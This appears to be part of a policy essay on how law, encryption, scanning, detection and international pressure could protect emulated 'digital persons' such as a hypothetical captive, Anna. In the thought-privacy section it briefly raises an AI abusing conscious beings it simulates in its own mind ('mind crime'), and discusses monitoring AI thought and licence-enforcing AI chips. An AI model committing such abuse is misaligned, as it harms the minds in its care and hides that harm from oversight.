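Sandberg's proposal to encrypt emulations protects Anna only if she, or someone she trusts, controls the key. In a mailing-list post, *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Jason Resch imagines giving someone else an encrypted copy of his brain state to run for a year. The host learns nothing about him, and only he can decrypt the state that comes back.

It is harder for a person who exists only inside the encrypted computation. She may remember the key, but everything she says leaves the computer encrypted, so she needs a device or a friend outside to decrypt it. Whoever controls that device can cut her off. Dividing the key among several people, as the clinic might do for a stored scan, would make it harder to cut her off.

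If the host holds the key, encryption protects a digital person from outsiders but not from the host. People can easily misunderstand who holds the key, as Bel-0 shows. De Poorter's announcement says that only the user holds it, but Belfort's page on limitations says that all users of the preview share one secret key and that the company has published the information used to generate it. Anyone who intercepts a prompt can therefore read it. Belfort recommends the preview only for test data. It has tried separate keys for individual users and promises them in later versions.

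A captor who holds the key can imprison a digital person with the same encryption that could otherwise protect her. An honest host cannot hear her complain, and officers who find the server cannot speak with her.

Encryption does not prevent every kind of abuse, even when the right person holds the key. Jayashankar and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption keeps data secret but does not guarantee that the host performs the right calculation. A host that knew which encrypted numbers represented Anna's pain signals could double them without reading them. Tampering with the encrypted home described earlier produces only noise, but homomorphic encryption is designed to allow meaningful changes to encrypted data. Anna would also need proof that the host had run the agreed program, which Belfort does not yet offer.

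Rescuers could exploit the same weakness. Suppose the captor has destroyed the only decryption key, but the police have the public key and the program. They could encrypt a message to Anna, or a pleasant landscape, and add it to her surroundings. They could also change the program to let her freeze her own state. They would have no way of knowing whether she had received the message or frozen herself. Alternatively, they could pause her and store the file in the hope that someone eventually breaks the encryption. A guardian might reasonably prefer this to leaving her alone indefinitely.

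### Forcing a suspect to disclose the key

Some countries punish people who refuse to unlock their data. In Britain the maximum sentence is normally two years, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. Someone who faces a longer sentence for torture would do better to refuse. A higher penalty would reduce this incentive, but it would also punish people who had forgotten a password.

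The American case of Francis Rawls shows how the process can reach a stalemate. Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant, refused to unlock hard drives that investigators believed contained images of child abuse, saying he had forgotten the passwords. A judge jailed him for contempt in 2015. The drives were still locked when he was released more than four years later, after an appeal court ruled that the law allowed him to be held for at most 18 months.

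Compelled disclosure also conflicts with the right not to incriminate oneself. German law does not require a suspect to reveal his password, although in 2025 the Federal Court of Justice allowed police to press a suspect's finger to his phone to unlock it. American courts disagree about passwords. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2019 that a suspect could refuse, while New Jersey's ruled in 2020 that a suspect had to comply.

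In Anna's case, prosecutors could separate rescuing her from punishing the employee. A judge could order him to disclose the key and forbid the prosecution to use it, or anything it revealed, against him. Prosecutors might still use the clinic's records to convict him of copying her. This would answer much of the constitutional objection, but it would weaken the torture case. The employee might still refuse out of spite, or because he didn't trust that he would be protected.

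A disclosure law could also endanger lawful digital persons. The key to an emulation exposes her memories and private thoughts, which reveal more than the letters and photographs on someone's phone. Police investigating her host might demand the key even if she was only a witness. A court should treat an order to hand it over as a search of her mind and let her own lawyer oppose it. If inspectors only need to know whether the host obeys the rules, they may be able to use attestation without anyone's key.

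### Banning computers that cannot vouch for their software

A legislature could instead ban running powerful computers without attestation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI chips that report some facts about their work, and chips that stop operating without a valid licence. The same design could prevent a processor from running any emulation software that a regulator had not approved. This could help Anna even in a country that permits her abuse, provided the manufacturer had to obey the laws of a country that prohibits it.

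O'Gara and colleagues warn that such chips would have to resist physical tampering, possibly by states, and that governments could use them for surveillance. Their proposals concern AI chips, which made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023. Extending the ban to the ordinary servers that could also hold an emulation would affect businesses, universities and many private owners.

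General-purpose software creates another gap. An attestation may correctly show that a chip is running an approved programming language, but the chip's owner may have written an emulator in that language. To close this gap, regulators would also have to approve the programs written in the language, and so decide what people may compute.

Homomorphic encryption has a similar loophole, since attestation can show that an approved program is doing encrypted calculations but not what the numbers represent. Banning such programs would harm legitimate users. 田 reports that Chinese banks are exploring ways to assess small companies' credit while their data stays encrypted. Requiring a licence only for encrypted computing on the scale of a brain would affect hardly anyone today, since even the low estimate is 46,000 processors. But as costs fell, more ordinary users would reach the threshold, so the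 law would become more intrusive just as hidden emulations became affordable.

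## What would inspection cost in privacy?

Police forces have complained for years that encryption deprives them of evidence they have a legal right to see. American officials call this "going dark". A judge may authorise a search, but the police can't unlock the phone or read messages that only the sender and recipient can decrypt. The best-known dispute followed a shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software that would help unlock one attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case the following March after paying someone else for a way into the phone.

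Encryption also stops companies from checking their own systems. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, complain about this in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms*. If only the sender and recipient can read a message, the company's servers cannot compare its pictures with a list of known abuse images. In 2021 Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC and passed 20,038 to local police forces. More than 6,500 people were arrested or attended voluntary interviews over child abuse offences that year, but Levy and Robinson had no data on how many of those cases began with a report.

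The usual reply is that the police have lost one kind of evidence and gained several others. In 2011 Peter Swire and Kenesa Ahmad described a "golden age for surveillance", because phones record where people go and companies record whom they contact. The FBI weakened its case in 2018, when it admitted that it had overcounted locked devices. It had reported nearly 7,800 in one year, and the Washington Post put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000.

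This reply is convincing in the commercial case, where encryption does not hide the records of customers, payments and hosting accounts, but it fails in the solitary case, which produces no such records.

### Apple's plan to scan photos on the phone

Client-side scanning checks private files without breaking encryption. Software on the user's device examines each file before the device encrypts or sends it. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a child protection organisation supplies a list of codes computed from known illegal images and a software update installs the list on every device. If a device finds a match, it alerts the company, which may check the file again before reporting the user.

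Apple published the first concrete design in August 2021. It covered photos that American users were about to upload to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, and worked as follows:

1. The phone computed a NeuralHash code for each photo and compared it with a list of known abuse images. Cryptography hid both the list and the result from the phone's owner.
2. The phone uploaded the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher", which contained the result and a small copy of the picture.
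3. The voucher for each matching photo gave Apple one share of a key. Apple needed about 30 shares to work out the key, so it could not read the matching vouchers of anyone with fewer matches.
4. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's staff would look at the small copies. If they saw child abuse, they would close the account and report its owner to NCMEC.

The key can be split using simple geometry. Two points determine a straight line, so if the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, anyone with two points on the line can work it out, while a single point reveals nothing about it. A more complicated curve can require 30 points instead.

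Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. NeuralHash made three false matches in Apple's tests on about 100 million innocent photos, but Apple assumed a much higher rate of one in a million when it set the threshold of 30 matches. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photos would expect 0.1 false matches, and reaching 30 would be practically impossible if the errors were independent. However, people often take many pictures of the same scene, and if one matches by mistake, the others probably will too. Apple's reviewers were meant to catch such mistakes, but they would have to look at a customer's private photos to do so.

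Within weeks, researchers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and were producing deliberate false matches. More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to drop the plan, mainly because they feared governments would demand searches for other material. Apple replied that it would refuse, and would accept only codes that child protection organisations in at least two countries had supplied. Anyone could avoid the scan by turning off iCloud photo storage, which made the scan less intrusive but easy for offenders to escape.

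Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for stored photos. In 2023 it said that scanning everyone's private files would give data thieves new openings and could lead to wider surveillance, much as its critics had argued. Abuse victims sued the company in December 2024 for dropping the plan.

### The case against scanning everyone's devices

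Abelson and colleagues, 14 specialists in computer security and cryptography, object to the whole approach and not only to Apple's version. Their argument has six premises:

1. Client-side scanning searches everyone, without a warrant or any suspicion.
2. It can examine files that their owners never meant to share.
3. Only a policy decision restricts it to its original targets.
4. Users cannot check what it is looking for.
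5. It gives attackers a new way into every device.
6. Offenders who understand it can evade it.

They conclude that no design can help the police substantially without putting law-abiding people at undue risk.

The claim about searching everyone is hard to dispute. Abelson and colleagues compare client-side scanning to intercepting a whole population's messages, and think countries that forbid one should forbid the other. Defenders can reply, as with the forgetful inspector, that a program reporting only crimes exposes very little. This holds only if nobody can secretly change the program.

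Levy and Robinson think this danger is manageable. Child protection groups around the world could keep one consistent list, vouch for it publicly and let auditors examine it in private. Cryptography could then prove that devices used only that list. This is a good safeguard against secret additions, but it cannot stop a parliament from openly adding new targets. Abelson and colleagues point out that EU officials were already discussing terrorism and organised crime as possible targets.

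The scanner's update system is also a target. French and Dutch police took over the update server of EncroChat, a phone service popular with drug dealers, and sent its users an altered update that exposed their messages. Criminals or a foreign government could do the same with a scanner installed on everyone's devices. Abelson and colleagues also worry about violent partners, who often have access to their victims' phones.

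Levy and Robinson distinguish between offenders and victims when they discuss evasion. Someone who trades abuse images may well use an altered app with no scanner. But a child being groomed has no reason to remove a program that warns her about the conversation and offers to report it. Such a program could run entirely on her phone and send nothing unless she agreed. This is the strongest part of their defence, because the program protects the person whose phone it runs on.

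A digital person could benefit from a similar program on a lawful host's computer if she controlled it. But the employee controls Anna's machine, so he is like the offender with the altered app. Universal scanning would therefore search the computers of millions of honest owners while he ran Anna on one without the scanner.

### What the law allows in late 2026

The EU rules that allow companies to scan private messages are still temporary. Since December 2020, a privacy directive has protected the confidentiality of online messages and email. In 2021 the EU made an exception for companies that voluntarily scan for child abuse, but it expired on 3 April 2026 because legislators could not agree to extend it. They adopted a replacement in July. It will apply until 3 April 2028, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

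The replacement, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), lets companies look for known and new abuse images and for attempts to groom children. A person must confirm new material before the company reports it. The exception does not cover messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" seem to rule out client-side scanning, since the app will encrypt a message that is still waiting on the sender's phone.

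Permanent rules have been under negotiation since 2022. The European Commission's first draft included client-side scanning, which both the Parliament and the member states rejected, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). The Parliament wants judges to approve each search, and wants searches limited to particular users and known material. At least nine governments want companies to remain free to scan all users for known images, new images and grooming.

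The position on encryption may also change. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the member states' meetings, would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the voluntary rules. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. The next negotiating session is on 8 December. The campaigner Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, reports that nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning. In *Chat control evaluation report*, he quotes the Commission's admission that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate.

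Britain's powers are broader. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can secretly order a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied, if a judicial commissioner approves. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom require services to use approved technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages. While Parliament was debating the 2023 act, a minister said Ofcom would use this power only where it was technically feasible.

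In early 2025 the press reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud data from users worldwide. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers that February and challenged the order before a tribunal, which refused to keep the existence of the case secret. In August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand. By October newspapers had reported a new order, limited to British users.

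Courts have been more willing to accept mass surveillance with safeguards than a general weakening of encryption. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found Britain's safeguards for bulk interception inadequate but did not forbid the practice. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), it held that Russia could not require the messaging service Telegram to decrypt private chats, because this would weaken encryption for every user. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2008 that the state may secretly search a computer only if there are concrete signs of danger to an exceptionally important interest, such as someone's life or freedom. Anna's captivity would probably meet that test, but the mere possibility that some computer held a captive would not.

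None of the European scanning rules would require anyone to look for Anna, since they cover messages and not programs running on rented servers or home computers.

American law offers a possible argument for an inspector that reports only crimes. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed police to lead a drug-sniffing dog around a stopped car without suspecting that it held drugs, because the dog would reveal only illegal drugs. But in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), it ruled that bringing such a dog to someone's front door was a search, for which police normally need a warrant. Justice David Souter objected in *Caballes* that dogs make mistakes, so a sniff can lead to searches of innocent people. An automatic inspector would make mistakes too, and on a much larger scale.

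### A hundred captors among ten million machines

Suppose a country has ten million computers able to run an emulation, and 100 of them are running one illegally. Nobody has built a detector for emulations, so the following figures are based on the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured for their classifier of AI training. It detected 98.9 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work.

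At those rates, one check of every machine would catch about 99 of the 100 captors. It would also flag 3.06 per cent of the 9,999,900 innocent machines, or about 306,000. Only one alarm in 3,100 would be genuine. If an officer spent an hour on each alarm, a single round would take about 180 officers a year.

The alarms would also be weak grounds for a search. A judge is unlikely to authorise a search of someone's home on a one in 3,100 chance. Levy and Robinson warn against tips that amount to "Our AI says Person X is probably involved in something dodgy" and give police no evidence to examine.

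Repeating the check could help a great deal if errors were independent. The table shows how many machines would fail every check. Its last column instead assumes that a tenth of the innocent machines flagged in the first round run something, such as a lawful brain simulation, that the detector always mistakes for an illegal emulation.

| Checks failed in a row | Captors caught | False alarms if errors are independent | False alarms if a tenth recur every time |
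|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 306,000 | 306,000 |
| 2 | 98 | 9,400 | 39,000 |
| 3 | 97 | 290 | 30,900 |
| 4 | 96 | 9 | 30,600 |

If errors are independent between checks, more than nine in ten of the alarms that remain after four checks are genuine. If the same errors recur, only about one in 320 is genuine, and further checks of the same kind barely help. Recurring errors are more realistic, because a program that looks like an emulation in one check will probably look like one in the next. Inspections may also miss the same captors repeatedly, because an operator can reuse a disguise that works.

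How the authorities combine checks also matters. If they checked every machine daily and acted on any single alarm, about 61 per cent of innocent owners would come under suspicion within a month, assuming the errors are independent.

Following the first check with a different kind of check works better than repeating it. The authorities could compare the flagged machines with a register of licensed simulations, then ask the remaining owners what they are running. Because a captor could lie, the authorities would eventually have to search some machines and compare the files with fingerprints of stolen scans. Each stage would reduce the number of innocent people affected by the next, but the later stages would be the most intrusive.

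Regulators could also make the detector less sensitive. Rahman and Tajdari note that their classifier outputs a probability, so its user can choose the probability that triggers an alarm. For half of the alarms to be genuine after one check, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about 3,000-fold, to one in 100,000, without the detector missing many more captors.

The same detector is much more useful when investigators already have suspects. Suppose the clinic's records show that 20 employees could have copied Anna's scan, and one of them is now running her. Checking their computers would almost certainly flag the captor and, on average, 0.6 innocent colleagues.

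### When a search reads someone's thoughts

If a digital person lawfully lives on a computer, her memories, fears and half-formed plans are stored in the same memory an inspector would search for a captive. The inspector would read her thoughts, even if it forgot everything afterwards.

Human rights law protects thought more strongly than it protects privacy. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government may restrict privacy to prevent crime, but it may not interfere with thoughts a person keeps to herself. Police could easily respect this rule while they had no way to read minds.

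In a German murder case, police secretly recorded a suspect talking to himself in his car, and a court used the recordings to help convict him. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the conviction in 2011. It held that such private speech was so close to thought that a court could not use it, however serious the crime. A direct record of Anna's thoughts should receive at least the same protection.

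Why thought deserves this immunity is less obvious. Mendlow (2018), in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?*, bases the immunity on two principles. People have a right not to have others directly and forcibly manipulate their minds, and the state may punish something only if it may, in principle, use force to prevent it. Since the state may not use mind control to remove a murderous intention, it may not punish the intention either. Mendlow rejects the usual explanations that thoughts are harmless, innocent or impossible to prove. A firm intention to kill, for example, can be as dangerous as reckless driving, which the state punishes.

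Forcible mind control of humans is mostly hypothetical, but an official with access to a digital person's file could delete one of that person's intentions. On Mendlow's account, digital persons therefore need immunity from mind control at least as much as humans do. But his argument does not directly rule out reading their minds, because an inspector can read a thought without changing or punishing it. The case against reading has to rest on privacy and on the likelihood that people think less freely when someone may be watching.

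Bostrom and Shulman suggest an exception for "mind crime", which an AI might commit by creating conscious beings inside its own mind and abusing them. Rules to protect those beings "may need to monitor and restrict" what happens in an AI's private thought. They also hold that freedom of thought needs adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities in that area.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Mendlow defends thoughts about other people, whereas a mind crime has an actual victim. A novelist who imagines torturing someone hurts nobody, but if the imagined person were conscious, that person would be held captive in the novelist's mind. The state may enter a house to free a captive, and the same reasoning supports entering a mind. The rescue would be much harder to justify if removing the victim meant altering the host's own thoughts, because Mendlow's principle forbids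 that manipulation.

This exception should not apply to someone like Anna. Her emulation reproduces a human brain, so she can imagine other people only as vividly as a human can. A mind with the capacity of one human brain also has little computing power to spare for a second person. A legislature could therefore forbid ever inspecting the thoughts of human-sized emulations, and consider monitoring only much larger minds.

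The law would then have to define where a digital person's mind ends. If a resident ran a captive as a separate program on her computer, that would be an act like any other, and an inspector could look for it without reading her thoughts. But she might join the captive's program to her own and claim that the captive was part of her mind. The size of the combined program would be a warning sign, since a human emulation should not need twice the usual number of neurons. An inspector could count neurons without learning what any of them represented.

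### Warrants, audits and universal scanning compared

Inspection can take three main forms, and each would have different results in the two test cases:

| | Commercial case | Solitary case | Innocent people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted warrants | Can succeed if a customer or payment leads to the server and the host country helps | Can succeed if the clinic's records point to the employee | A few for each investigation |
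| Random audits | Useful only if the host country allows them | Would probably take decades to find him | Everyone whose machine inspectors select |
| Universal scanning | A reputable host would detect the run, but a complicit one could ignore it | Misses an offline machine unless its chips enforce the check | Every owner, with 306,000 false alarms a round at the rates above |

Random audits of homes perform worst. If inspectors examined one per cent of the ten million machines each year, they would make 100,000 searches and find, on average, one of the 100 captors. The audits might deter some potential captors, but a one per cent yearly risk is small for someone who expects to escape notice.

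Audits make more sense for businesses that host digital persons. There would be far fewer of them, they would have agreed to inspection when they obtained a licence, and their residents might welcome an outside visitor. Courts also accept such visits more readily. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the US Supreme Court let police inspect a vehicle scrapyard without a warrant because the state already regulated that trade closely. Inspectors of digital hosts could interview residents and count the running copies without reading anyone's thoughts. They could discover that a licensed host was secretly running a second copy of a resident, though they would not have stopped the theft from Anna's clinic.

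Of the three approaches, only universal scanning could find a captor whom nobody suspects and random checks would probably miss. To find the employee, it would need chips in every home that stop working unless they are regularly checked, and far fewer false alarms than the borrowed rates imply. Until such a detector exists, Germany could protect more people with less loss of privacy by auditing licensed hosts and requiring clinics to record every access to a scan.

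## Can countries that shelter abuse be pressed to stop it?

The country with Anna's servers can refuse to ban the business, reject German requests for help and stay out of every treaty. Germany and its allies could then penalize it for refusing. Since 2000, governments have penalized countries with weak laws against money laundering (disguising the profits of crime).

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, leads that campaign. It has about 40 members, including most of the world's large economies. Its 40 recommendations include checking the identity of bank customers and making it a crime to fund terrorists. The recommendations don't have the force of a treaty, and most governments had no say in writing them. Even so, FATF (2026) describes a global network of more than 200 jurisdictions, most of which have promised through regional bodies to follow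 them.

The FATF publishes two lists and updates them every February, June and October. The grey list names countries that have agreed to correct serious weaknesses by a set date. The black list names countries that have made too little progress, and in the worst cases the FATF calls on other governments to take countermeasures. The lists have stood as follows since October 2026:

| List | Countries | What the FATF asks of others |
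|---|---|---|
| Black, with countermeasures | North Korea, Iran | End relationships with North Korean banks and close their branches; restrict new branches in or from Iran |
| Black, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Check transactions more closely, in proportion to the risk |
| Grey | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Take the weaknesses into account when judging risk, without cutting off whole groups of customers |

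The measures come from *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, Finanssivalvonta. FATF's grey list, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), had 22 countries in June. Four of them were removed in October, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

### How a listing leads to a new law

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, describe how the FATF evaluates a country. The political scientist Julia Morse, in a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, explains what banks and governments do next. The whole process has six steps:

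1. About five experts from other countries study the country's laws and visit it for around ten working days.
2. They write a report, which the FATF's members discuss at least 27 weeks after the visit.
3. A country with too many failing marks gets time to improve. If it does not, the members list it.
4. Foreign banks raise the country's risk rating. They question customers there more closely, delay payments and sometimes stop dealing with its banks.
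5. Sending and borrowing money becomes slower and dearer, so local banks press their government to comply.
6. The government changes its laws, evaluators return to check, and the members remove the country from the list.

The FATF has no power over banks, but national regulators do. Morse puts the fines for poor customer checks at close to $2 billion in 2021. In the Philippines, lending from foreign banks fell sharply when the FATF threatened to move the country to a harsher category. Companies that handle the money migrants send home then campaigned for reform.

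### What a listing costs

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a study for the International Monetary Fund, covers 89 countries, mostly emerging and developing ones, from 2000 to 2017. Missing data reduced the sample to 81, of which 28 had been on the list. Because listed countries often have other troubles that frighten investors, a program chose the most relevant of 2,842 control variables, which included exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates. In the seven quarters centred on a listing, capital inflows were lower by 7.6 per cent of GDP, give or take three percentage points. With a window of three quarters, the difference was 4.8 per cent of GDP. These estimates depend on few events, since listings accounted for only about 0.7 per cent of the observations.

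Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list. Using a related method, they estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by 2.3 per cent of quarterly GDP, less than a third of the earlier figure. They also compared money flows just before and just after the publication date, when little except the listing should have changed, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. They put the total cost at about one per cent of a year's GDP. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after leaving the list.

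Several older studies found that listing countries had little or no effect. Kida and Paetzold cite Kudrle, who found no systematic effect on banking in 38 tax havens, and Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, who found no consistent effect on total bank flows in 126 countries. Using monthly records of payments between banks, Collin, Cook and Soramaki found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments, but the number they sent did not change consistently.

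Lagarda and Verastegui think that annual data hid the effect in much of this work and that some banks reacted before the official date. Another possibility is that a listing often adds little to what banks already know, because they consult many other lists and buy detailed profiles of individual clients.

According to Morse, fewer than 10 countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism in 2001, about 20 had strong laws against it in 2009, and more than 100 did in 2015. The attacks of September 2001 had persuaded governments that the problem was serious, but most of the strong laws came only after the FATF began its present system of listing countries in 2010. This timing supports Morse's view that the list drove the change. Governments may have acted mainly because they expected a listing to hurt them, whether or not it would have. A new list of countries that shelter the abuse of digital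 persons would have no reputation for hurting the countries on it, so a haven might wait to see what happened to the first country listed.

### Nauru gives in and Iran holds out

Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 inhabitants, is the best precedent for a small computing haven. As its phosphate ran out in the 1990s, it sold banking licences to foreigners. About 400 banks had no offices or staff there and shared one government postbox. In 1999 a Russian central bank official said that $70 billion had passed through them the year before, and several large Western banks stopped handling dollar payments to Nauru. The FATF put the island on its first blacklist in June 2000 and called for countermeasures in December 2001. Nauru abolished the postbox banks over the next three years and left the list in October 2005.

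Other countries could cut Nauru off and lose almost nothing, and a postbox bank is worthless if no foreign bank will send it money. Nauru also gained another source of income in September 2001, when Australia began paying it to hold asylum seekers. A computing haven under pressure might likewise need a new business, which could harm people too.

Iran has been under pressure for much longer. The FATF called for countermeasures in 2009, suspended them in 2016 when Iran agreed to a plan of reform, and restored them in full in 2020. Finanssivalvonta reports that Iran has still not carried out most of the plan. In 2026 the FATF objected to the broad exceptions Iran had attached to the United Nations conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing. American sanctions had already cut Iran off from much of the world's banking, so it had less to lose from a listing. Opponents of reform in Tehran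 also fear that it would expose Iran's payments to armed groups abroad and its ways of avoiding sanctions.

### What critics say about the lists

Critics complain that governments pass laws to satisfy the evaluators and then don't enforce them. Myanmar left the FATF's first blacklist in 2006 but has been on the current one since October 2022, according to ANI's *FATF Updates High-Risk Jurisdictions List* (2026). The FATF is now pressing it to deal with a huge online fraud industry. Many of the fraud compounds hold workers captive, and some are in areas the government does not control, so punishing the government may not free the workers there.

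For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested compliance by posing as customers and asking more than 3,700 firms in some 180 countries to set up companies for them. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, which suggests that years of pressure on havens had changed how firms there behaved as well as the law. The FATF's current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on whether laws work in practice.

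Listing also hurts poor countries more. Lagarda and Verastegui found that bank inflows fell by 2.1 per cent of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing countries, compared with 0.9 per cent in advanced ones. In October 2024 the FATF decided to focus on its own members and richer countries, and to spare the least developed ones unless they posed a serious risk. Two years later, Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands are the only rich places on the grey list.

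Charities suffer when banks refuse to send money to risky countries. The FATF asks that its lists not disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or money that migrants send home. But this request gives banks no reason to take the risk, because a regulator can fine them for one bad payment and they lose only a little business by turning away an honest charity.

Powerful countries mostly avoid being listed by the FATF. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible mark for its ability to find out who owns American companies, but the FATF never listed it. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put it on either list. Membership does not guarantee protection. Turkey, a member, changed its law on terrorist financing after a threat of suspension and later spent almost three years on the grey list. South Africa, another member, was on it from 2023 to 2025.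 But no country as powerful as the United States or China has been on the current lists.

### A list of hosting countries

Governments could start with the FATF, whose recommendations require countries to punish the laundering of profits from serious crimes, including kidnapping and human trafficking. Its members added tax crimes in 2012. If they also added the unauthorised running of digital persons, the host country would have to treat the captor's income as proceeds of crime or risk being listed by the FATF. However, each country can define the crimes in its own way, and the FATF's evaluators know more about banks than about servers.

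A separate body would need members that control something the haven wants. The United States designs most of the leading AI chips, Taiwan manufactures them, and a Dutch company makes machines the factories need. A few such countries could set a standard before the rest of the world agreed, as the G7 did with money laundering. The EU could also act alone. It already keeps its own list of countries with weak controls on money laundering, according to the European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level*.

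Evaluators would first check that the country's law banned unauthorised copying, unauthorised running and torture. They would then have to find out what happened in practice:

- whether hosts need a licence, and whether inspectors visit them and speak to residents
- how quickly police preserve data when a foreign prosecutor asks
- whether courts have convicted anyone
- whether a stranger can rent a thousand processors under a false name

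The last check would repeat the *Global Shell Games* experiment with hosting companies. It would be more informative than the number of convictions, which may be low only because the police are not looking.

### What could replace access to banks

| Lever | Why the haven needs it | How it might manage without |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Hosts must replace old hardware to keep their prices competitive | Keep old machines running, smuggle chips or buy from a country outside the group |
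| Foreign cloud companies | They build data centres and serve local firms | Use local companies, probably at a higher price |
| Network links | Customers abroad need a live connection | Use satellites or cables through a friendly neighbour |
| Payments | The business has to collect its fees | Accept cryptocurrency |

Chip controls would work slowly, because the haven's existing machines would keep running for years. Smuggling would also weaken the controls. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Even a fairly small smuggling operation might supply the 12,500 H100s needed to hold Anna's model.

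Cutting network links would be much faster, but it would hurt everyone in the country. When a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, repairs took five weeks, and people had to rely on limited satellite connections. A digital person living lawfully in the haven would be worse off than a human resident, because she could not call for help or send her file abroad. Any government planning a blockade should first give digital residents time to leave.

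Blocking payments to the business is more precise and would be a better first step. For a grey list, the closest equivalent to banks' extra checks would be requiring chip sellers and cloud companies to find out who their customers in a listed country are and what they plan to run. Chip registries could help them do this. Banks check their customers because regulators fine them if they don't, and chip sellers would need the same incentive.

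### Whether hosting could pay for the penalty

Lagarda and Verastegui's results suggest that a listing costs a country one per cent of GDP a year. Renting processors for one copy of Anna would cost $17.5 million a year, on the middle estimate of her computing needs. If a fifth of that stayed in the host country as taxes, wages and payments for electricity, the country would gain $3.5 million a year per copy.

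| Host country's GDP | Yearly cost of a listing | Copies of Anna needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million, roughly the size of Nauru's economy | $2 million | 1 |
| $10 billion | $100 million | 29 |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | about 1,430 |

A listing costs a country more the larger its economy is, but the income from a data centre doesn't depend on the size of the economy. A tiny country could therefore profit from a single captive, while a large one would lose money unless the trade became enormous. Sheltering the abuse would also become more tempting as other havens gave in, because the last country to permit it could charge whatever its customers would pay.

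Countermeasures change this calculation because they target the hosting income itself. A haven that cannot buy chips or receive payments will eventually have little to sell, however small its economy. Countermeasures would be most effective against a country that also hosts many lawful digital persons. Its government would risk a whole industry to protect a few abusive businesses, and the honest hosts would have reason to campaign for a ban, as the Philippine remittance companies did for reform.

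### Powerful states and state-run abuse

Britain's campaign against the slave trade shows how much the strength of the country being pressed matters. After 1845 the Royal Navy seized Brazilian slave ships, eventually even in Brazil's harbours, and in 1850 Brazil passed a law that largely ended the trade. But for decades the United States refused to let British officers search American ships, so slave traders of other nationalities flew the American flag. The United States agreed to searches only in 1862, during its civil war, when Abraham Lincoln's government had its own reasons to oppose slavery.

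A large country with its own chip factories, cloud companies and banks could refuse just as firmly. It could also retaliate by withholding minerals or closing its markets. If it belonged to the body that kept the list, it could probably block its own listing, since the FATF decides by consensus. Other countries could still sanction individual hosts and punish their own citizens for buying access. They might get further by offering mutual inspections of data centres. As in the American case, a change of government might do more than outside pressure.

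Pressure is least likely to work when the state itself runs the abuse. A secret service could steal a dissident's scan and interrogate as many copies as it liked. The Convention against Torture probably does not cover Anna's captor, but it could apply to the service's agents. Even so, a listing would require the government to act against its own officers, and it could keep the machines on a military base where no evaluator would see them.

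North Korea is the nearest parallel. It has faced countermeasures since 2011, but the FBI held it responsible for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. In October 2026 the FATF said the country's connections to the international financial system had increased. Denying such a state chips might limit how many copies it could run, but it would need only one copy to interrogate someone. Dissidents would be safer if no scan of them existed, or if someone abroad held part of the key to it.

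### What the model needs, and what it could do for Anna

A list can work only if the countries enforcing it broadly agree that digital persons can be wronged. Hardly any government openly defends money laundering, but the host country might sincerely believe that software cannot suffer. It would then see a listing as an attempt to impose a foreign philosophy, and some of the countries expected to pressure it might agree.

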